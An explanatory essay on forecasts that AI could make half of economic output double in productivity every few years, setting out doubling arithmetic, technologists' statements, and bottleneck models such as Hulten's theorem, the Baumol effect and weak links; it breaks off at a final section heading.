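# Could half of economic output double in productivity every few years? How to interpret and test the forecast

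## What the forecast claims, and who makes claims like it

Several prominent technologists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make large parts of the economy more productive at roughly the pace at which computers improved. They usually compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years. In their view, software that can reason, write and plan will take over so many tasks in offices, laboratories and eventually factories that output per hour of work will double every few years. In the United States, such a doubling has historically taken about a generation.

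Suppose that half of a country's output comes from activities whose productivity doubles every three years (the fast half), while productivity in the other half does not change (the slow half). This is a general version of the claim, not a quotation. Most of the technologists who make such claims speak of the whole economy, of prices, or of "intelligence", and the differences between their versions matter a good deal.

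### Productivity, output and cost

"Productivity" normally means labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. In the United States it grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), an essay from a technology-policy think tank. At that rate output per hour doubles in about 30 years and quadruples in about 60, whereas under the forecast the fast half of the economy would quadruple its output per hour in six years.

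*Pro productivity policies in the US* (2025) defines total factor productivity (TFP) as the output that a given set of inputs yields. The inputs include capital (machines, buildings, software) as well as labour. If a firm buys its workers better machines, output per hour goes up, but part of that gain is the return on the added capital. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, therefore divide growth in labour productivity into better labour quality, capital deepening (more capital per hour of work) and TFP growth, which is whatever remains.

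Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. It equals hours worked multiplied by productivity (output per hour), so productivity can double without raising GDP if people work half as many hours.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. An insurance office settles 1,000 claims a month with 100 hours of labour at $50 an hour and $1,000 of software and equipment, so each claim costs $6. The office then buys AI tools, cuts labour to 50 hours and spends $2,500 a month on software and equipment, so each claim costs $5. Output per hour has doubled, while TFP has risen by 20 percent, because the office now uses $5,000 of inputs to do what took $6,000 before. Either figure could correctly be called the gain in productivity. The cost per claim has fallen by 17 percent, and the office still settles 1,000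 claims a month.

### The arithmetic of doubling

The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a steady growth rate. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, its annual growth rate *g* is

*g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1

and, going the other way, *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). For slow growth there is a familiar shortcut, which is to divide 70 by the percentage rate: 2 percent a year gives 35 years. The shortcut drifts at high rates (for 26 percent it gives 2.7 years instead of 3), so the full formula is safer here.

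| Doubling time | Growth per year | Level after 10 years | Level after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times | 181 times |
| 3 years | 26% | 10 times | 32 times |
| 5 years | 15% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 35 years | 2% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

People often confuse a single doubling with repeated doubling. If AI doubles the productivity of some activity over three years and then improvement stops, productivity in ten years will be twice today's. If productivity keeps doubling every three years, it will be about ten times today's. Evidence for a single doubling, however good, does not establish that another will follow, because the first may have come from automating the easiest tasks.

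Economists draw a similar distinction between a gain in the level of output and a gain in its growth rate. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, summarises an analysis by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that contains both. They supposed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work accounts for about 60 percent of the economy. Together, these assumptions imply that total output rises by 18 percent, after which growth returns to its old rate. They then added a lasting increase of one percentage point in annual growth, reasoning that more efficient researchers innovate faster, and in that version output nearly doubles over 20 years. The affected share of the economy is close to that in the three-year example, but the productivity gain for cognitive workers is 30 percent once rather than 26 percent every year.

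### What technologists have said

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the oldest of the well-known statements and the most aggressive mathematically. Kurzweil wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate, rather than its output, would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from the 3.5 percent a year that he described as the Federal Reserve's "speed limit" for safe growth, the rate would reach 7 percent after ten years, 14 percent after twenty and 28 percent after thirty. The economy would reach a three-year doubling time only around 2031, and would keep accelerating after that. Growth in the United States has not followed this path so far. It exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026).

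Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the idea in terms of prices. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) asked readers to imagine a world in which, for decades, everything from housing and education to food and clothing "became half as expensive every two years". He reasoned that labour is the driving cost at many stages of production and that AI will push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. If robots build a house using solar power and materials they have mined on the spot, the house costs little more than the hire of the robots, and if other robots make those robots, the hire is cheap too. Altman called the slogan a rallying cry and said that technology could deliver it, but gave no starting date. To estimate the dividend from a proposed national fund, he assumed a much slower pace, with the value of American companies and land roughly doubling in ten years,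 which for companies was the average of the past century. He remarked separately that growth would be "extremely rapid" once AI began to arrive.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, comes nearest to naming half of economic output. In a podcast interview of 26 September 2025 (Singju Post, 2025), he said that human intelligence represents perhaps 55 to 65 percent of world GDP, which he put at $50 trillion, and supposed for the sake of argument that AI would augment it by $10 trillion. He reasoned that half of the $10 trillion would have to go into computing infrastructure every year. The $10 trillion is thus what customers would pay for AI, in a market that Nvidia supplies, and is little guide to how much they would gain. Huang illustrated the gain with an employee on $100,000 a year who becomes two or three times as productive with the help of a $10,000 AI. Doubling that employee's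 output for 10 percent more money raises output per dollar by about 82 percent. Huang did not suggest that the employee's output would double again three years later, and he gave no date for the economy as a whole.

Other forecasts concern GDP directly. On 24 December 2025 Elon Musk wrote that "double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months", and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if applied intelligence is a proxy for economic growth, "which it should be". The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, which reprinted the post, took it to refer to US GDP, although Musk named neither a country nor a measure. Triple-digit growth means an economy that at least doubles every year, and his forecast of it depends largely on the assumption that output grows in step with the amount of intelligence at work. Nine months later, according to *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*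 (Phillips, 2026), he said that AI would double the world economy. That claim sounds similar but is much weaker, because a single doubling, if spread over ten years, needs growth of about 7 percent a year.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects Musk's assumption. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the computing power available to the industry was growing about threefold a year, but that he did not believe the economy would grow anywhere near that fast. He thought growth of 10 to 20 percent a year was possible. He also worried that the average might hide a split, with growth of perhaps 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it and little change elsewhere. This would also divide the economy into a fast part and a slow part, but by geography instead of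 by type of work.

Sholto Douglas, a colleague of Amodei's at Anthropic, advised people in a 2026 post to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Musk endorsed the post. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), quotes the post and interprets it as growth of 100 percent a year. But the quoted words include no interval between doublings. Two doublings within the decade would take growth of about 15 percent a year, and three about 23 percent. Douglas was more conditional in remarks reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好*, where he said that AI might add productive capacity equal to another world GDP by the early 2030s if investment in computing power kept growing fast. That would be one doubling, and it would be of capacity rather than of goods and services bought.

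Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October 2026 that AI developments could take American output from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 (International Business Times, *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP*, 2026). The number came from Anthropic's internal economic models, and Clark admitted that it sounded very outlandish (The News International, *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030*, 2026). It implies growth of about 10 percent a year over four years, or somewhat less if the $44 trillion includes inflation. Moll and Imas observe that Anthropic's published model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario it labels "extreme", so Clark's figure is probably near the top of the company's range.

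Some people who expect very fast growth don't expect it soon. In this debate "explosive growth" usually means, following Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), that the world economy grows by 30 percent a year, ten times the average since 1900, and so doubles every two to three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a start-up that aims to automate all work, expect explosive growth. But in a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil put the arrival of AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does at around 2045, and Besiroglu only about five years sooner. They reasoned that jobs consist of many more separate skills than outsiders suppose, and that AI had gained a major new capability only about once every three years. Both also helped to build GATE, an economic model that produces 30 percent annual growth by 2035 under its default settings.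 Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying that he does not personally predict average growth of that size in the United States over the next ten years, since the model could be wrong and his own timelines are longer. The 30 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions, and people who cite it as Erdil's forecast have misread him.

The table converts each statement into a doubling time, where the wording allows it.

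| Who and when | What grows | Implied doubling time | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | The economy, at a rising rate | 20 years at first, under 3 by about 2031 | Already under way in 2001 |
| Altman, March 2021 | What a fixed sum of money buys | 2 years | "For decades", no start date |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025 | The economy | 2 to 3 years, on Davidson's definition | Full automation of remote work around 2040 to 2045 |
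| Huang, September 2025 | One worker's output | A single doubling or tripling | None given |
| Musk, December 2025 | GDP | 7 years or less, then 1 year or less | By mid-2027, then about 2030 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | The whole economy | 4 to 7 years | After very capable AI arrives |
| Douglas, 2026 | The economy | Unstated | The 2030s |
| Clark, October 2026 | American output | About 7 years | By 2030 |

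Almost everyone in the table has a stake in the success of AI, which is a reason to read their wording closely. It is hardly a reason to dismiss what they say, because they also see the technology before others do. They disagree widely, and so do other published forecasts. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent.

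### Questions that make a claim testable

A forecast like this can be tested only if its author first says which activities it covers, because some industries improve much faster than the rest in any decade and are easy to pick out afterwards. "Half" is also ambiguous, since it could mean half of all tasks, half of all hours worked or half of the value of output. Huang's version covers work that depends on human intelligence, which is broad but leaves out most physical labour, while Altman's covers everything. Altman's is therefore easier to refute, because one large category that fails to get cheaper is enough, and he concedes in his essay that housing, healthcare and higher education had been getting more expensive.

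Huang and Altman also use different measures, since Huang's claim is about output per hour of work and Altman's is about the prices households pay. Prices track TFP fairly closely as long as wages, rents and profit margins hold steady, but they can also fall because wages have fallen, or stay high because land is scarce or sellers keep the gain. Huang could therefore be right and Altman wrong if workers become twice as productive but their employers don't cut prices. Output per hour can't be used for a fully automated factory, which has no hours of labour to divide by, so the only sensible measure there is TFP or cost per unit.

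A third candidate is the price of AI, which enthusiasts sometimes cite as if it measured economic progress. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's February 2025 remark that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, far faster than Moore's law. In the insurance office, however, the AI tools are one input among several, so a tenfold fall in their price would reduce the monthly software bill but not the 50 hours of labour.

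A forecaster should also say beforehand whether official statistics will show the gain. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that they would miss much of it, because statisticians allowed for quality improvements of only 0.5 percent a year, while academic estimates were 1.5 percent. That one-point gap matters when productivity is growing at 2 percent a year, but if it were growing at 26 percent, the statistics would still show most of the growth. In later work, which FAI discusses, Kurzweil argued more broadly that free digital services create enormous value that GDP leaves out. He may be partly right, but anyone who expects the benefits of AI to appear mainly outside GDP is forecasting welfare, and needs to name another measure by which to judge the forecast.

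Altman and Huang also differ on whether the gains repeat. Huang described an employee becoming two or three times as productive and did not mention further gains. Altman described prices halving every two years. Over twenty years they would halve ten times, which would bring a $300,000 house down to about $300. Neither said when the changes would start. Altman's dated predictions were about what computers would be able to do (read legal documents within five years, work on assembly lines within ten), not about prices.

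Musk gave dates, and the deadline for his shorter forecast falls between late December 2026 and late June 2027, but the forecast still needs a more precise measure of growth. Statisticians publish growth both for whole years and for single quarters at an annual rate, and one strong quarter after a recession can reach double digits without any help from technology. A bet on which Moll and Imas have staked their own money is an example of a complete statement: real GDP per head in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The three-year example needs similar detail. It could state that, across a named list of industries that made up half of American output in 2026, real output per hour will reach twice its 2026 level by 2029 and four times the 2026 level by 2032. If only the first target is met, output per hour will have doubled once rather than repeatedly.

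### Levels before growth rates

Growth rates are hard to judge by instinct because few people can say offhand what 4 or 15 percent a year adds up to over time. Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate that implies. Someone who expects incomes to double in that time, which would be a remarkable change, is forecasting growth of 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

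Growth will not jump overnight, so the required rates are even higher. If the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year for the next five years, it will have to grow about 6 percent a year for the following ten to double within 15 years.

Moll and Imas expect people to give lower forecasts when asked about levels, but that may be because a lifetime of slow growth shapes which levels seem plausible. A person asked in 1800 to imagine the incomes of 2000 would also have guessed far too low. Moll and Imas, whose own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 percent, accept that standard growth theory doesn't rule out growth of 10 percent or more. They show that an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth when given reasonable-looking parameter values and enough automation. So an implausible level does not refute a forecast by itself. Asking about levels is still useful because it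 makes forecasters defend both the growth rate and the level it implies.

If output per hour in the fast half of the economy doubles every three years, it will be 32 times higher after 15 years. Work that now fills a 40-hour week would then take 75 minutes. After 30 years, it would take a little over two minutes.

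## Calculating what the fast half does to the whole economy

How much the fast half adds to total growth depends on its share of spending, which changes as its products get cheaper. Over one year the change is small enough to ignore, and a rule economists have used since the 1970s gives roughly the right answer. Over ten years, productivity growth of 26 percent a year in the fast half could make the whole economy less than twice as productive or more than five times as productive, depending on how people respond to the lower prices.

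### The rule for small changes

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in a competitive economy, a small rise in one industry's TFP raises total output in proportion to that industry's sales divided by GDP. This result is called Hulten's theorem, and the ratio of sales to GDP is called a Domar weight. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) works through a case in which a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending becomes 10 percent less productive. By Hulten's theorem, GDP should fall by a fifth of 10 percent, or 2 percent. In the paper's model, it falls by 2.2 percent once all prices and quantities have adjusted.

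The weights use sales, not value added, because some of what an industry sells goes into other products. Suppose a miller sells $40 of flour to a baker, who sells $100 of bread to households. GDP is $100, so the miller's weight is 0.4 and the baker's is 1. If both produce 1 percent more from the same inputs, the economy produces 1.4 percent more bread, because the baker gains from cheaper flour as well as better baking. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) describes this as a multiplier that runs through intermediate goods. Domar weights add up to more than one because they include this effect.

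The three-year example leaves out this complication. Each half sells only to final buyers and uses only labour, so sales equal value added, labour productivity equals TFP, and the fast half has a weight of 0.5. By Hulten's rule, 26 percent growth in the fast half should raise total output by about 13 percent in the first year. The exact figure is between 11.5 and 13 percent under any of the assumptions considered below, so the rule works well for a single year.

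Hulten's theorem works less well for large or repeated changes because it uses the weights from before the change. Whether the fast half's weight rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. If a product's relative price falls by 10 percent and people buy about 5 percent more of it relative to other things, the elasticity is 0.5 and they spend a smaller share of their money on it. At an elasticity of one the share stays the same, and above one it rises. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) extends the theorem by one step to allow for these shifts. Where substitution is hard, bad shocks do more damage than the original theorem implies and good shocks bring less benefit.

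The best-known example of such damage is the oil shortage of the 1970s. Oil had a modest share of world spending, but there was little to replace it when it became scarce, so its share jumped. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that allowing for this rise in share almost triples the estimated impact of the oil shocks on world output. AI would instead make something abundant, and each further improvement would then apply to a smaller share of spending.

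### Two halves and one workforce

A formula that lets the shares change needs a few assumptions. Total hours of work stay fixed, workers move freely between the two halves and earn the same wage in both, and prices equal labour costs. Let *A* be output per hour in the fast half relative to its starting level, and *s* the elasticity of substitution between the halves. With a wage of *w*, a unit from the slow half costs *w* and a unit from the fast half costs *w*/*A*. Dividing the wage by the average price of the two, with the weighting that corresponds to *s*, gives the amount one worker can produce and buy:

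output per worker = [0.5·*A*^(*s*−1) + 0.5]^(1/(*s*−1))

The fast half's share of spending is *A*^(*s*−1) / (*A*^(*s*−1) + 1), and its share of the workforce is the same.

After ten years of doubling every three years, *A* is 2^(10/3), or about 10.1. When *s* = 0.5, *A*^(−0.5) is 0.315. Half of that, plus 0.5, is 0.657, and raising 0.657 to the power of −2 gives 2.31. When *s* is close to zero, the term in brackets is 0.5/10.1 + 0.5, or 0.550, and the result is 1/0.550, or 1.82. At *s* = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *A*, which is 3.17, and at *s* = 2 it becomes the average of 10.1 and 1, which is 5.54.

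| Elasticity (*s*) | Output per worker after 10 years | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 10 | Fast half's share of spending after 10 years | Ceiling on output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.8 times | 11.5% | 2.3% | 9% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 11.9% | 6.0% | 24% | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 12.2% | 12.2% | 50% | None |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 13.0% | 23.1% | 91% | None |

The four cases are almost impossible to tell apart in the first year. By the tenth year, the economy is growing at close to the usual American rate in one case and ten times as fast in another, even though productivity in the fast half grows 26 percent a year in both. A year or two of good data on the fast half would therefore be of very little help in predicting how the economy will be doing a decade later.

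The ceilings come from letting *A* grow without limit. If *s* is below one, the term with *A* in it shrinks toward zero, leaving 0.5^(1/(*s*−1)), which is about 2 when *s* is near zero and 4 when *s* is 0.5. Total output cannot exceed that multiple of its starting level, however productive the fast half becomes. With *s* at 0.5, the first doubling of the fast half's productivity raises total output by 37 percent, the second by 30 percent and the third by 23 percent.

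### Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect

Suppose *s* is near zero, so people consume the two halves in nearly fixed proportions, and a basket of both takes 100 hours of work, 50 for each half. Ten years later, the fast half of the basket takes 5 hours and the slow half still takes 50. Now 100 hours of work produce about 1.8 baskets, and 9 percent of those hours go into the fast half. If the fast half took no time, 100 hours would produce two baskets.

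Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. If the rest takes half the running time, the program can never run more than twice as fast. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* applies the same formula to research, following a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, automation can make researchers at most ten times as productive, however fast the machines are.

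Economists usually explain this through prices and call it the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Employers in the slow half have to pay as much as those in the fast half, or their workers will leave. With *s* at 0.5, real wages rise 2.3-fold over the ten years. A hairdresser in the slow half gives no more haircuts per hour than before but earns 2.3 times as much, so the price of a haircut rises 2.3-fold relative to the average price of everything else people buy. Products of the fast half cost less than a quarter of what they did. People buy more of them, but not enough to offset the lower price, so spending and jobs shift towards the slow half.

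American farming has already been through something similar, but much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that TFP in agriculture grew by 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021, a roughly tenfold rise that the fast half would achieve in ten years. Americans did not eat ten times as much, so farming shrank as a share of the economy, and further progress in it now adds little to total growth. Across all industries, Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the growing weight of slow sectors took 20 percentage points off the total rise in American TFP between 1948 and 2014. This was about 0.3 points a year, a noticeable loss when TFP was growing by little more than 1 percent a year. The gap between fast and slow sectors in those decades was much smaller than 26 points.

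All of the table's figures assume that workers displaced from the fast half move to the slow half. If they all stayed where they were or stopped working, the slow half's output would never rise. With *s* at 0.5, the economy would reach 1.8 times its starting output after ten years instead of 2.3, with a ceiling of 2 instead of 4. With *s* near zero, it would not grow at all, because people would have no use for more of the fast half's products without more of the slow half's. The need to retrain, licensing rules and housing costs in growing cities would all hinder workers from moving, so the real economy would fall somewhere between these cases and the ones in the table.

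### The bottleneck argument and the evidence for it

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this reasoning into the economics of AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth". They modelled AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, growth can become explosive if machines take over everything, including research. As long as something essential is not automated, growth remains limited by the sectors that are hard to improve, as Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) summarise in *Bridging Distant Ideas*.

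Jones and Tonetti have since quantified the argument. In their model, output requires many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Machines can completely replace people within a task, but doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though almost everything else worked.

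Jones and Tonetti use a baseline elasticity between tasks of 0.3. They base it on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, including a literature survey that found an average of 0.3 and two recent papers that estimated 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat all of these estimates as upper limits because the studies count two responses to rising wages as substitution. Firms buy more machines for the tasks machines already do, and they also give machines new tasks.

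In the three-year example, an elasticity of 0.3 gives 2.1 times the starting output after ten years, and 0.7 gives 2.6 times. The choice among published estimates therefore makes little difference to a ten-year forecast. It matters more over a longer period, because output can never exceed 2.7 times its starting level in the first case and about 10 times in the second. The estimates may also measure the wrong thing. They describe how firms combine machines and workers, whereas *s* in the example describes how buyers choose between the two halves of the economy's output, and the two elasticities need not be equal. The Baumol effect in the American data suggests that *s* is also below one, at least for the sectors that have progressed fastest so far.

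Computers offer a separate check. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Over the longer run, the number of transistors on a chip has multiplied about 50 million times, and the price of computing has collapsed. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen as a result. Computers also spread to new tasks after 2000, which should have raised their share too, so the decline is even stronger evidence that computing is a poor substitute. But the rise in the 1990s shows that new uses can increase the share for several years despite falling prices, and AI may have many new uses still to come.

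Jones and Tonetti calculate that if software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP, became free and unlimited, output would rise by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less at 0.3. They then make the same assumption about half of all paid work, which they take to be roughly the part a remote worker with a computer could do. That work accounts for a third of GDP, and infinite productivity in it would raise GDP by 18 percent. The gain is this low because the calculation holds output from all other tasks constant, so the displaced office workers do nothing else. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the two-sector formula would give a gain of 78 percent. The actual gain should lie between these figures, probably nearer 18 percent in the first few years.

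Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with people moving between tasks as machines take over. In one version, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. In an updated version of this scenario, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" in the May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

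The three-year example runs in the opposite direction, with growth starting at about 12 percent and slowing if *s* is below one. The results differ because the boundary between fast and slow work stays fixed in the example, whereas in the simulations machines keep taking over tasks that people used to do. Jones and Tonetti find that this shift explains most of past growth. If the set of tasks done by machines had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth since then, because improvements in machines would have applied to an ever less important part of production.

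That estimate depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate the share of tasks machines had taken over in each industry and period. Using its estimates, they find that machines have been improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and most of the finding disappears. The idea that growth comes from moving the boundary is plausible without these numbers, but how fast it moved in the past is much less certain than the two-decimal precision of the estimates implies.

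### When the slow half keeps shrinking

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that the slow half may not stay slow. The forecast that half the economy will double in productivity every three years could mean that a fixed list of industries will improve at that rate, as in the example, or that at any given time half of all spending will go to activities improving at that rate. On the second reading, the fast half keeps its weight of 0.5, output grows by 12.2 percent a year for as long as the forecast holds, and there is no ceiling.

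For that to happen when *s* is below one, activities have to keep crossing from the slow half to the fast half, because otherwise the fast half's share of spending falls. If each activity crosses at its old productivity, which then doubles every three years, the formula implies that about 11 percent of the remaining slow work must cross each year when *s* is near zero, 8 percent when it is 0.3 and 6 percent when it is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year across American business, and they use 4 percent for the computer industry. At their elasticity of 0.3, automation would therefore have to proceed almost five times as fast as it has in the whole economy, and twice as fast as in the industry where it has been fastest, for the forecast to hold.

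The data behind those historical rates end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems could do much office work, so they can't rule out a faster pace. Windows on Theory considers a case where the share of research tasks left to humans shrinks by three-quarters every year, in line with the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The post calls this very aggressive and arguably unrealistic, and suggests that a decline of about 9 percent a year is more reasonable. Even that would raise productivity tenfold within one or two decades if AI also kept getting cheaper. How fast it got cheaper would matter less than how many tasks it took over.

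The ceilings rise quickly once little slow work is left. When half of the work is slow, output can reach at most 2 times its starting level if the elasticity is near zero, and 4 times if it is 0.5. With a tenth left, the limits are 10 and 100 times, and with a hundredth left, they are 100 and 10,000 times. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last part of the slow half. Jones (2026), in the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

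Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the model but disputes the delay. The post expects AI and robots to overtake people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, and the world economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. It also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This last claim goes too far, because the same arithmetic would apply to whatever became scarce next, which the post itself suggests could be energy. The post's evidence is also weaker for robots than for software, because it extends a trend measured on computer tasks to physical ones.

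No one knows how long it might take to automate the physical half. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which half of the economy is cognitive work and half is physical, and replacing an hour of human work takes ten million times as much computing for physical tasks as for cognitive ones. With computing capacity growing by 22 percent a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. The inputs are rough, and the example assumes an elasticity of one. At that elasticity, the delay hardly matters for growth, because output would still rise by more than 10 percent a year between those two dates, or about 3,000-fold in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, the physical half would cap total output during those eighty years.

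### Models in which growth explodes

The GATE model, from the research group Epoch AI, contains bottlenecks of the same kind. *GATE* (2025), the model's technical paper, links investment in computing and better algorithms to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. More output then pays for more computing. The main difference from a model of ordinary automation is that AI workers are much easier to add than human ones, because they can be added by building chips, while new human workers take years to grow up.

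Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent. Their setting for bottlenecks corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, which is within the range that Jones and Tonetti cite, so GATE's fast growth doesn't depend on ignoring bottlenecks.

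This result is compatible with the ceilings calculated earlier. If AI did 30 percent of tasks at no cost and never took on more, the two-sector formula with an elasticity of 0.6 would cap output at about 2.5 times its starting level. An economy growing by 20 percent a year takes five years to reach that cap. Growth of 20 percent can therefore start well before AI does most of the work, but it can continue only if AI takes over more tasks, which it does in GATE within a few years. The comparison is approximate because GATE also includes ordinary capital, which the formula leaves out.

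Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. They call its default prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they added three optional settings that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers can't change tasks. With all three on, growth is 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation. The model leaves out the robots that physical work would require and the time firms need to adopt new technology. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot fully explain the gap. Investors may have been far too cautious, but it is at least as likely that they saw obstacles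 the model leaves out.

Other recent models reach explosive growth by different routes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning that output becomes infinite at a definite date. Bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) produces a singularity from the accumulation of data and machines. Earlier models of this type generally needed machines to be good substitutes for people. In this model, machines can be poor substitutes at any given level of automation, because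 they take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate, until human labour hardly matters.

No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a singularity in a model means only that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it. These papers show that an elasticity below one does not rule out explosive growth, but each either assumes that automation will be fast enough or derives this from other assumptions about data and computing. Jones and Tonetti get an explosion from their model when they assume that machines improve as quickly as computers and take over every task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links, but they can agree about those and still differ by decades on when machines will take over the last human tasks.

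Early data may not settle the matter. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, the economy grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 percent to people forever. The permanent bottleneck affects growth only when the economy gets close to it.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to multiply 26 percent by one half and apply the resulting 13 percent for decades. Over 30 years, growth of 13 percent a year makes an economy 39 times as productive. With a fixed fast half, the formula gives 3.8 times for an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.0 times for one near zero. Even at an elasticity of one, where the shares never change, it gives 32 times, because with compounding the correct annual rate is slightly below 13 percent.

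Another mistake is to average the productivity levels of the two halves. If half the economy becomes ten times as productive and half stays the same, the average is 5.5 times the original level, but this values the extra output at the prices of ten years earlier, when it was still expensive. The average would be correct if people responded to lower prices by spending 91 percent of their money on the fast half, as they do in the table when the elasticity is 2.

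Sceptics also make mistakes, such as understating how much automation can raise GDP. Windows on Theory says that fully automating an industry that makes up a fraction *x* of the economy can multiply GDP by at most 1/(1 − *x*), so automating 30 percent of the economy would add at most about 42 percent. If workers can move between industries, that limit holds only when the elasticity of substitution is near zero. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 104 percent. Growth can also be fast even if there is a limit on the total gain. The lowest result in the table, 1.8 times starting output after ten years, requires average growth of about 6 percent a year.

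Finally, the formula uses the share of spending, which can differ from the share of tasks. An AI system that can do 30 percent of the tasks in an economy may be doing work that accounts for 10 percent of costs or for 50 percent. The formula also uses the share at the start, because the share shrinks as the work gets cheaper. After ten years of doubling, the fast half's 9 or 24 percent of spending might be mistaken for evidence that AI had transformed only a minor part of the economy.

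## Comparing the forecast with Moore's law in computing

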